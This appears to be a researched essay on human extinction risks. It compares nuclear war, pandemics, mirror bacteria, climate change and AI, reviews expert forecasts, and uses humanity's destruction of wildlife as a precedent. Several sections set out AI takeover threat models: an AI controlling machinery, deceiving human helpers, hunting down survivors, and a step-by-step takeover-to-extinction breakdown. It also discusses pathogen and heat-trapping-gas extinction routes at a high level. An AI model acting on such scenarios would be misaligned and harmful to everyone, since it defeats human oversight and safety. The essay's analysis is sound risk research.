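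Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect nuclear war to cause severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons generally don't. Ross thinks this is no coincidence, because a first strike is a poor threat if the country that launches it would starve along with its victims, and the laboratories benefit from a policy that keeps the threat credible. This is a good reason to want the two groups to work together, which Ross says the laboratories avoid, but it can't be used to work out how much soot a burning city makes. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

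The argument matters much less for extinction than for the billions of people who might starve, because even the more pessimistic side expects survivors.

### Why a pandemic leaves survivors

Disease has killed a far larger share of some populations than any war. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90 per cent of the indigenous people of the Americas after Europeans arrived, whereas the 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population. He knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

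One reason is that epidemics run out of people to infect. In the simplest model, where everyone mixes at random and each case would infect R others at the start, the share s of people who never catch the disease satisfies

s = e^(−R(1 − s)).

If R is 3, s is about 6 per cent, so about 480 million of the world's eight billion people would escape infection. Fewer would escape a more contagious disease. But people don't mix at random, and they mix much less once they see their neighbours dying.

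Some communities can also isolate themselves. In 1918 American Samoa turned ships away and had no deaths from influenza, while nearby Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. Tuvalu, a Pacific country of around 11,000 people, kept Covid-19 from spreading there until late 2022.

Isolated island communities matter more to human survival than scattered people who are lucky or immune. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave about 800,000 people alive, or one in a town of 10,000 if they were spread evenly. Many would die of hunger or injury before they found anybody else. An island that the disease never reached would still have its families, farmers and nurses. If a few thousand people are enough to revive the species, a disease would have to kill all but about one person in two million to cause extinction, and its victims would have to include everyone on the islands.

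People might be able to engineer a worse pathogen than nature has produced. Natural selection doesn't favour pathogens that kill as many of their hosts as possible, but someone designing a weapon might want that. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two ways such a pathogen could bring down civilisation. It might spread so fast that food, water and power supplies failed, or so quietly that most of humanity caught it before anyone fell ill. Most quarantines would start too late to stop the second kind, although a community with hardly any visitors might still escape. Both scenarios describe collapse, and he thinks extinction would more plausibly involve several pathogens or a pathogen combined with something else.

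### Mirror bacteria

Quarantine works only if the danger eventually passes. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about organisms that might never go away, which some of the scientists had hoped to make.

Many of the molecules in living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Proteins in all known life consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. It would work much like an ordinary bacterium, but immune systems would have trouble recognising it and breaking it down, because the molecules they use fit the usual shapes. The viruses and microbes that keep bacteria in check would have the same problem.

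The scientists concluded that mirror bacteria would probably evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and could spread through soil and water with little to stop them. An island might keep out a virus by turning away ships for years, but it would struggle to keep bacteria out of its fields for ever, and its people might lose their crops even if they stayed healthy themselves.

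"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" argues that certain mirror bacteria could probably live on common nutrients that have no handedness, even though most food would be the wrong shape for them. Nobody has tested how well they would do outside a laboratory, and a test would require making one. The case for mirror bacteria as an extinction threat therefore rests on careful reasoning from ordinary biology, which is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

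Nobody can make a mirror bacterium today. "Confronting risks of mirror life", a 2024 paper in *Science*, estimated that doing so would take at least a decade and a lot of money, and asked researchers not to try. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists broadly agreed that the complete organism shouldn't be made, but not on where research should stop. Mirror molecules on their own can't reproduce, and they could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* complained that there was still no agreed international plan for dealing with the risk.

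Mirror bacteria don't show that people can cause human extinction now, only that they might gain that ability within a few decades, even if no AI has goals of its own. Researchers also saw this danger early and asked one another to stop, which is unusual.

### Climate change

In "Climate Endgame" (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had neglected the worst that climate change could do, including human extinction. They worried mainly about warming combined with other troubles, and didn't claim that extinction was likely. They noted that by 2070, two billion people could be living in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C, compared with about 30 million now. Some of those places would be in countries with nuclear weapons.

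Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied that scientists already study extreme warming a great deal, often by assuming higher emissions than now look plausible, and that overstating the danger also does harm. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because there can be too many studies of very high emissions and too few of how societies would break down under them.

For climate change to kill everyone directly, it would have to make the whole planet too hot. One of the more alarming results that ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions is a model in which certain low clouds break up when carbon dioxide reaches 1,300 parts per million, adding another 8 degrees of warming. Before industry, the level was about 280. If each doubling adds 3 degrees, the total would be

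3 × log₂(1,300 / 280) + 8 ≈ 15 degrees.

That is more than the 12 degrees at which, according to Balbi and Lingam, large areas could become uninhabitable for mammals like us. But the carbon dioxide level is now about 430 parts per million, and at the recent rate of increase it would take roughly three centuries to reach 1,300. The scientists who built the cloud model also stress how uncertain it is. Even at 15 degrees, people could probably live near the poles, though perhaps not many.

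Other environmental damage could also be terrible without killing everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh finds no direct path to extinction from pollution, worn-out soil or the loss of other species, although each would leave societies less able to cope with the next disaster. A country short of food may be more willing to fight a neighbour, and a world recovering from a nuclear war would be badly placed to deal with a pandemic. This is also the more convincing way for climate change to contribute to extinction, though it would still take another disaster to kill everyone.

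### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would want to. Most of their answers apply equally to a human attacker with the same tools.

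They found no plausible way to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. People are too numerous and spread out for the world's warheads to target everyone directly. The warheads also couldn't contaminate all the farmland, or send up as much ash as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, even if the attacker chose the places that would burn best.

Vermeer's team found pathogens harder to dismiss. They thought a combination could probably be close to 100 per cent lethal. The main obstacle was again that some communities would isolate themselves, and the attacker would have to find and kill them in some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that they couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility".

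The third method was the only one they thought could kill everyone. Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, but industry can make gases that trap far more heat and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes could make everywhere on Earth too hot for people to live. Unlike a pathogen, the heat would reach every island and bunker without anyone having to look for them.

It would be very hard to do this in secret, though. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that somebody was releasing about 13,000 tonnes a year of a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, and they soon traced much of it to eastern China. The amount Vermeer describes is more than ten thousand times larger. An attacker would need a chemical industry the size of a major country's and years without interference. No terrorist group has that, and a government that carried out such an attack would make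 its own country uninhabitable.

The study concludes that none of the three methods would plausibly cause extinction unless somebody was trying to. An attacker would also have to control the necessary machinery, get help from people while deceiving them, and keep going after society had collapsed. The last requirement is especially awkward for humans. A group that releases a plague depends on the same hospitals, shops and power stations as its victims, and its members can catch the disease too. (The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI which had already taken control could take as long as it liked, but this doesn't help a human attacker.)

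Combining methods would make extinction easier to cause. The RAND report notes that a pathogen wouldn't have to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then hit the places where people had survived. It also warns that a small surviving population might not last through the next natural disaster.

Vermeer's study found one method that could cause human extinction and another that might, but both need an attacker who is as capable as a powerful state and wants everyone dead, and no such attacker is known to exist. The study therefore gives only limited support to his closing claim that "we humans don't need AI's help to destroy ourselves".

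### Who would want everyone dead?

The philosopher Émile Torres has studied people who might. Torres suggests imagining a button that would destroy humanity and asking who would press it. The answers include:

1. Apocalyptic believers, who think the world has to end before a better one can begin.
2. People with an unusual moral theory, for instance that preventing suffering matters so much that it would be better if nobody existed.
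3. Radical environmentalists who think the Earth would be better off without humans.
4. Individuals with a grudge against everyone. One of the two killers at Columbine High School wrote in his journal that no one should survive.

Some people think it would be better if humans died out, but very few of them are violent. Many want this to happen through people choosing to have no children.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, came closest to having both the wish to cause human extinction and some of the means. It had thousands of followers, a lot of money and trained scientists. In 1993 it tried to spread anthrax over a district of Tokyo but infected nobody, because it had used a harmless strain. In 1995 it released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

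Even Aum didn't want human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that it hoped to kill everyone except its several thousand members, who by Vermeer's estimate might be just enough people for the species to recover.

Several things make it less likely that anyone who wants to cause human extinction will have the means. The weapons that could kill the most people belong to states, and states want to survive. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in its biological weapons programme, but it wanted to threaten its enemies, and a disease that would also kill its own citizens was little use for that. Even a leader who stops caring about his people needs them to obey him. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of factories, bridges and power supplies that Germans would need to survive after the war, and Albert Speer and many local officials refused to carry out the order.

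A small group may contain only people who agree with its aim, but it has to find them without alerting the police, and most experts don't want their families to die. The group also can't practise on a large scale without revealing itself. Successful terrorist organisations tend to want things, such as territory or followers, that they couldn't have if everyone were dead.

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory that worked on defences against biological weapons, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. There is no sign that he wanted to kill everyone, but his case shows that an expert can turn to murder without anyone around him noticing in time.

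These barriers depend on the technology. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in a million would kill everyone if possible, that one in a million has the skills to make a serious attempt, and that the two are unrelated. In a world of eight billion people, the expected number with both is

8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 0.008.

If better tools gave those skills to one person in a thousand, the number would be eight. A serious attempt would probably still fail, but the world could no longer rely on nobody being able to make one.

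### Could AI bring the two together?

Advanced AI might be such a tool. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists loss of control and people using AI as a weapon as the two main routes to catastrophe that experts worry about. An AI that can explain a difficult procedure, spot mistakes and keep answering questions could replace some of the experts a group like Aum would otherwise have to recruit.

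In the best experiment so far, access to AI models made little difference to how well beginners did tasks related to making a virus. The randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025 and reported in 2026, involved 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group.

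Those percentages amount to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference. A standard calculation puts the effect of AI somewhere between about 9 percentage points worse and about 6 points better. At the upper end, AI would nearly double the success rate. The AI group also did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into virologists, but much weaker evidence about later models or people who already have relevant skills.

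AI developers have been more worried than the trial alone would justify. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education to make biological or chemical weapons. That November, its safety report on Claude Opus 4.5 also considered a higher threshold, which was substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Anthropic judged that the model hadn't crossed this threshold, but said it was becoming harder to be confident of that.

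Help to skilled groups is a greater extinction concern than help to beginners. A beginner who copied a known virus could cause a terrible epidemic, but known viruses leave survivors. Killing everyone would take something new, and probably several things at once. Better scientific advice would help with the design, but it wouldn't by itself supply factories, loyal followers, or a way to reach people on remote islands after ships had stopped running.

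## How do estimates of extinction from AI and from other causes compare?

Most people who have estimated several extinction risks rank AI highest, at three to a hundred times the risk from nuclear war or engineered pathogens. All of these numbers are judgements rather than measurements, and some of the best known include outcomes short of extinction.

The philosopher Toby Ord published an influential early set of estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) summarises its 2022 forecasting tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. They answered the latest survey in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's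 *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives more recent figures, from answers by the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel in May and June 2026. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* includes statements by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) includes statements by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic.

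| Who and when | Outcome | Period | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Extinction, or permanent loss of humanity's potential | 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 (median) | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | No limit | 5% | – | – |
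| AI researchers, December 2024 (median) | The same | No limit | 10% | – | – |
| Panel experts, May–June 2026 (median) | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 2% if AI advances slowly, 10% if rapidly | – | – |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | 10% | – | – |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | Over 10% | – | – |

Only the tournament gives separate figures for literal extinction from all three causes. Ord's figures also cover futures in which people live on but can never recover what they have lost, so his 10 per cent isn't directly comparable with the experts' 3 per cent. Scott Alexander overlooks this in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, treating Ord's total of about 16 per cent as a figure for extinction and comparing it with the tournament's totals of 6 per cent from experts and 1 per cent from superforecasters. He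 plausibly suggests that AI came out highest because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Extinction meant a fall in the world's population below 5,000. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters and in mixed teams. They read another team's reasoning before giving their final answers.

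Forecasters can normally be paid for being right, but no one would survive to be paid for correctly predicting extinction. The institute instead tried paying bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of what other participants would say. The people best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates for every kind of extinction, but this skill doesn't necessarily mean they understood the risks.

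Few people changed their minds. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single opening forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated questions and would have preferred live calls. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, which left fewer people to debate.

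The groups also differed from the start. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that takes extinction risks unusually seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear war. Disagreement about how AI works would explain little of this pattern, so part of it probably comes from people's general outlook on disaster or the way they handle small probabilities.

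*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. For a broader range of severe harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being, the worried group gave 40 per cent and the sceptics 30 per cent. The disagreement may therefore be partly about timing, but it is hard to tell how much because the second estimate covered more outcomes.

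### How its forecasts of AI have fared

Participants made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* the institute compared those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across this and three other AI tests, experts had given the actual results an average chance of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

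This is a reason to think the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is too low, but we can't tell from it by how much. A forecaster might choose a low number because powerful AI seems far off, because it probably wouldn't want to kill people, or because it couldn't reach everyone. The new evidence is mainly about how far off powerful AI is.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. For example, the experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The more accurate forecasters didn't lean towards any particular view of extinction.

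Experts may still underestimate AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI only a 30 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Alpöge announced a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, the year after the survey. It counts as AI solving the problem only if mathematicians accept the proof and Claude did enough of the work.

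### Extinction or loss of control?

The AI Impacts question combines two outcomes, AI killing everyone and AI taking control but keeping everyone alive. A researcher who sees a 10 per cent chance of only one of these outcomes should answer 10 per cent, whichever it is. The median answer doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the answers alone don't show whether researchers had become more worried about death or about losing power.

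The mean answer rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. The mean is higher than the median because some researchers gave very high estimates. In the 2024 edition, about a quarter put the chance at 25 per cent or more.

Another common worry is that people frightened of AI are more likely to answer. About 10 per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded, down from 15 per cent in 2023. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looks for names. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds with evidence from 2023. The invitation didn't mention risk, AI Impacts paid participants, and researchers who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5 per cent.

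That is fairly good evidence that activists didn't produce the result. But it also makes the number less reliable, because someone who has barely considered the subject has little reason to say 5 per cent rather than 0.5 per cent. AI Impacts asks readers to treat the figures as rough estimates.

A self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who came to a Harvard event on the subject. Their mean answer to nearly the same question, before the event began, was 50.5 per cent.

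Researchers may also have become more concerned since December 2024, when 34 per cent of those surveyed preferred AI to develop more slowly over the next five years. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. The questions in the two surveys differed, so the results are only weak evidence of a trend.

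### No base rate, and very small numbers

Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, meaning how often something has happened before. Human extinction has never happened, which is informative about natural causes because our species has survived for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If nature had a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be

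0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent,

so the natural risk is probably lower than that. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years, and an AI capable of taking over the world has never existed, so their history rules out very little. Freitas-Groff tried to fill the gap with other kinds of event, but the result depends on which events one chooses.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. A probability of 10 per cent is especially hard to test. If everyone is alive in 2036, Hinton won't have been proved wrong, because his figure gives survival a 90 per cent chance. Hinton seems to agree about the difficulty. He called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it" in the same interview.

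Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 per cent. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. The examples may have caused some of the drop. An employee of the institute expects experts and superforecasters to be less easily swayed, which seems likely. But even a much smaller effect could exceed the difference between 0.38 and 0.074 per cent.

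### What individuals mean by their numbers

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of "doom" from AI, ranging from under 0.01 per cent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that people define "doom" differently. The list gives 46 per cent for Paul Christiano, but he published that figure in 2023 as the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent.

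The conditions attached to an estimate can also affect how it compares with others. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate by Marcus Williams of OpenAI of a 70 per cent chance of extinction within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. It also cites an estimate of about 50 per cent by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without giving a period.

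Reports of these estimates tend to change or omit the time span. Hubinger's estimate was for "the next decade", but the Los Angeles Times' summary says "this decade", which would leave about four years instead of ten. In late 2024 Hinton gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction within 30 years. The American senator Bernie Sanders has cited Hinton in his campaign to ban superintelligence, and the Common Dreams report on this gives the 10 to 20 per cent without the 30 years. Hinton's newer figure, 10 per cent in a decade, implies a higher risk than his old one if the risk stays constant. Over 30 years it would reach 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent.

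### From takeover to a dismantled Earth

A single figure for "doom" also doesn't show how little of it has to do with computronium. To separate the steps, suppose for illustration that misaligned AI has a 20 per cent chance of taking over, which is close to Christiano's 22 per cent. The next two steps use Greenblatt's estimates for Redwood Research that everyone dies in 25 per cent of takeovers, and that industrial expansion causes 60 per cent of those extinctions (15 of the 25 percentage points). He gives no separate figure for taking the Earth apart, so the 10 per cent in the last row is arbitrary.

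| Step | Chance, given the steps before | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over | 20% | 20% |
| Everyone dies | 25% | 5% |
| Industrial expansion kills them | 60% | 3% |
| Machines later use most of the Earth's mass | 10% | 0.3% |

Industrial expansion accounts for 3 of the 5 percentage points, and the other 2 come from the takeover itself or from AIs that want people dead. Only 0.3 of the 3 points involve converting the whole planet, and even in those cases people would probably be dead before the conversion began.

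The result is much more sensitive to the second row. Levin's figures imply that about 78 per cent of takeovers leave nobody alive or only a tiny, captive remnant, which would raise the 5 per cent to about 16 per cent. Someone who accepts both Greenblatt's 25 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for extinction must put the chance of a takeover at only about 1.5 per cent. Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements about the second row should change what anyone does, since people would lose control of the future either way.

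### Are the other dangers comparable to AI?

The 2026 panel estimated the risk this century of disasters that kill over a tenth of humanity. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert attributes about 30 per cent of that risk to AI, and more than twice as much to all other dangers combined. If AI progresses rapidly, its share is 67 per cent, and the other dangers combined are still half as large.

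The case is weaker for extinction. The tournament's experts put engineered pathogens at a third of the figure for AI, and so did Ord for his broader category. These numbers are rough enough that someone who shares their views could fairly call the two risks comparable. Superforecasters would disagree, since their figure for pathogens is 38 times lower than their figure for AI. Both groups in the tournament put nuclear war at about a fifth of their figure for AI, which is comparable only on a generous reading. Ord put it at a hundredth, which is clearly too low to be comparable.

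Subtracting the superforecasters' median for AI from their median total of 1 per cent leaves 0.62 per cent. This isn't anyone's estimate of the risk from other causes, because the two medians can come from different people.

These forecasts run to 2100 or beyond, so they don't measure the destructive power that people have today. An estimate for engineered pathogens includes whatever biologists learn to make by then, perhaps with help from AI. If a terrorist group used an AI to design a plague, the result could count under AI or under engineered pathogens. Some members of the 2026 panel thought AI was becoming so involved in everything that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others still saw the main non-AI dangers as substantial on their own.

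## Is humanity's own use of the Earth a precedent?

People rarely hate the animals they wipe out. They clear a forest because they want a field, and whatever lived there dies or moves away. The ants in Soares's comparison die under a skyscraper for a similar reason. This record is good evidence that a capable agent can destroy others on a huge scale without malice. It is much weaker evidence about whether an AI would hold back, because a lot of the surviving wildlife and livestock is either useful to people or impossible for them to remove.

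### The weight of mammals

Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, compared living things by the carbon they contain, so that differences in water content wouldn't distort the result. They estimated that humans contain about 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, livestock 0.1 billion and wild mammals 0.007 billion. By this measure, people and their livestock outweighed all wild mammals by about 23 to one.

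Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) gives newer figures, from a 2023 study by Lior Greenspoon and colleagues. People make up 36 per cent of the 1.1 billion tonnes of living mammals, livestock and pets 59 per cent, and wild mammals 5 per cent. The human figure is the easiest to estimate, and the researchers multiplied 7.95 billion people by an average weight of 50 kilograms. For livestock, they multiplied counts from FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, by typical weights for each region. Wild mammals are harder to estimate because the researchers had worldwide population totals for only about 6 per cent of land species. Those species account for most of the weight, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the rest.

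Other biologists, led by Luca Santini, preferred to estimate the mass of wild mammals by scaling up from local population densities. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, repeated that calculation and got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species, which they considered unreasonably high. Their own total for all wild land mammals is around 22 million tonnes, about the same as the mass of the world's dogs. Using 55 million instead would raise the wild share of total mammal mass from 5 per cent to about 8.

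| Date | Wild land mammals (million tonnes) | People and domestic mammals (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years ago | 120 | Under 1 |
| 10,000 years ago | 90 | Under 1 |
| 1850 | 50 | 200 |
| Today | 22 | 1,050 |

The early figures for wild mammals are very uncertain, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* says that most people who repeat them ignore this. The decline since 1850 may also be steeper than estimated, because the researchers assumed that the total weight of a land species hadn't changed since then if they had no records for it, according to Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World’s Balance of Mammals* (2025).

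### Concrete and farmland

Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, used records of material flows to estimate the total weight of the solid objects that people have made and still use. Most of it is concrete, gravel, brick and asphalt. In 1900 this total was about 3 per cent of the dry weight of all living things. It has since doubled roughly every 20 years, and it overtook the dry weight of living things in 2020, give or take six years. Counting the water in living things moves the date to about 2037, while adding demolished buildings and other solid waste to the dry-weight comparison moves it to 2013.

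Nearly all this material came from rock, so the crossover does not in itself mean that there is less life on Earth. People have reduced the amount of life mainly by clearing and managing land, which has roughly halved the weight of the world's plants since farming began.

Spread evenly over the Earth, the human-made mass comes to

1.1 × 10¹⁵ / 5.1 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.2 kilograms per square metre.

That is about a fifth of the mass of the thin layer of collectors and computers in the earlier surface-conversion calculation, and about two ten-billionths of the planet's mass. People have set a precedent for industrial expansion and gone some way towards surface conversion, but they have done nothing like taking a planet apart.

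Farming takes up far more land than building. FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025) puts agricultural land at 4.8 billion hectares in 2023, more than a third of all land. That includes pasture, where some wild animals can still live. According to Our World in Data's *Land Use*, farming takes up 44 per cent of land excluding glaciers, deserts and other barren ground, and livestock and their feed take up 80 per cent of farmland. Our World in Data's *Half of the world's habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024) estimates that farms covered less than 4 per cent of the land that isn't ice or desert a thousand years ago.

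The total agricultural area has recently stopped growing, and it fell by 2 per cent between 2001 and 2023 because pasture shrank by more than cropland expanded. Down To Earth's *Expanding agricultural area no longer viable* reports that farm output tripled between 1964 and 2023, mostly through better crops, irrigation and other improvements on existing land. This spared a great deal of wild land, though farmers were mainly trying to grow more per hectare. Higher yields spared land partly because people can eat only so much. An AI with better solar panels would also need less land for a given amount of power, but it would leave the rest alone only if its demand for power had some limit.

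### How fast are species disappearing?

Biologists usually measure extinction in species lost per million species per year. *A review of recent and future marine extinctions* gives a natural rate of 0.1 to 1 for marine invertebrates in the fossil record, and up to 1.8 for some groups of large animals. Published estimates of the current rate on land range from 0.1 to 260, mainly because most species are small and nobody has assessed their status.

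Mammals have better records. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* counts 80 mammal species lost since 1500, compared with about 5,700 alive today. This works out at

80 / (5,780 × 525) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ per year,

or 26 per million species per year, about 14 times the highest of those natural rates.

Extinctions aren't necessarily speeding up. Kristen Saban and John Wiens studied 912 extinctions from the past 500 years and found that the rate among plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago (Stolte, 2025, *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*). They dated each loss mainly by when someone last saw the species (*What new extinction data reveal about the state of life on Earth*, 2025). That method can undercount recent losses, because biologists may wait many years before declaring a species extinct.

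Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, tested for this problem in genera, which are groups of closely related species. They found that 102 genera had gone extinct, 0.45 per cent of those that conservationists have assessed, and that 76 per cent of the lost genera had lived only on islands. When they added 37 "possibly extinct" genera, the worst decades were still between 1870 and 1910, but some decades from the 1960s onwards also had fairly high losses. The slowdown is probably real, though smaller than it appears from the confirmed cases alone. Part of it may have happened because many of the most vulnerable island species were already extinct.

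*Circling the drain* objects that counting lost species misses most of the damage, which consists of local populations dying out. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga*, for example, reports that the combined weight of medium and large mammals at 73 sites in a Brazilian dry forest had fallen by an average of 77 per cent, from 390 kilograms per site to 90.

### Harm that nobody intended

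People can drive species to extinction with little hostility towards them, as happened with the tree snails of French Polynesia. In the 1970s, officials introduced a predatory snail from Florida to control another imported snail that was eating crops. The predator instead ate the native tree snails, which hadn't competed with anyone for land or food. *Extinction accounts* reports that 52 per cent of the species in their family died out within ten years, the fastest such loss on record.

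People did such damage before modern industry too. About half of all land mammal species weighing over 40 kilograms went extinct between 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, partly because of human activity. Our World in Data estimates that probably fewer than five million people were alive at the time. Hunters had no way to count mammoths across a continent, and they may not have known that a species could go extinct.

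A superintelligent AI would know what its factories were doing to people, which makes accidents like the one in Polynesia a less exact precedent. Those accidents involved careless agents, whereas Soares and Yudkowsky fear an AI that foresees the deaths and goes ahead. People also cause harm knowingly, as when they clear forests despite knowing what lives there.

### Why people spared the rest

Some of humanity's restraint clearly comes from care. Zoos bred the last Polynesian tree snails for decades and have returned some to the islands, although the snails have no commercial value. Governments have designated about a sixth of the world's land as protected areas. In the Brazilian study, the places with the most remaining mammals were protected, though governments may have chosen places that were already rich in wildlife. Wiens partly attributes the fall in extinction rates to conservation.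 By a common estimate, the world spends somewhat more than $100 billion a year on conservation, or about 0.1% of its income. Some of that money protects water supplies and tourism rather than animals for their own sake.

Humans have often protected other species late, when they had little to lose by holding back. The weight of the world's marine mammals has fallen by about 70 per cent since 1850, but Nautilus reports that it began to recover after a moratorium on industrial whaling in 1986. By then hunters had killed most of the large whales, and other oils had replaced whale oil.

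Humans protect other species that they depend on. Cattle make up 38 per cent of the weight of all mammals because people want beef and milk, and Soares expects this protection to fail once people can make something better from the same material. *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships* cites projections that growing meat from cells could free up to 99 per cent of the land used for livestock. Most of the cattle would then presumably disappear. Even with this protection, farmers usually slaughter beef cattle within two or three years, though a cow can live for about 20.

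As cars, lorries and tractors replaced horses and mules in the United States, their number fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about three million by 1960. The number later recovered to several million, largely because people enjoy riding. Soares argues that people could survive in the same way if an AI enjoyed having them around, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to build an AI that would. The example also shows that affection may support a much smaller population than usefulness did.

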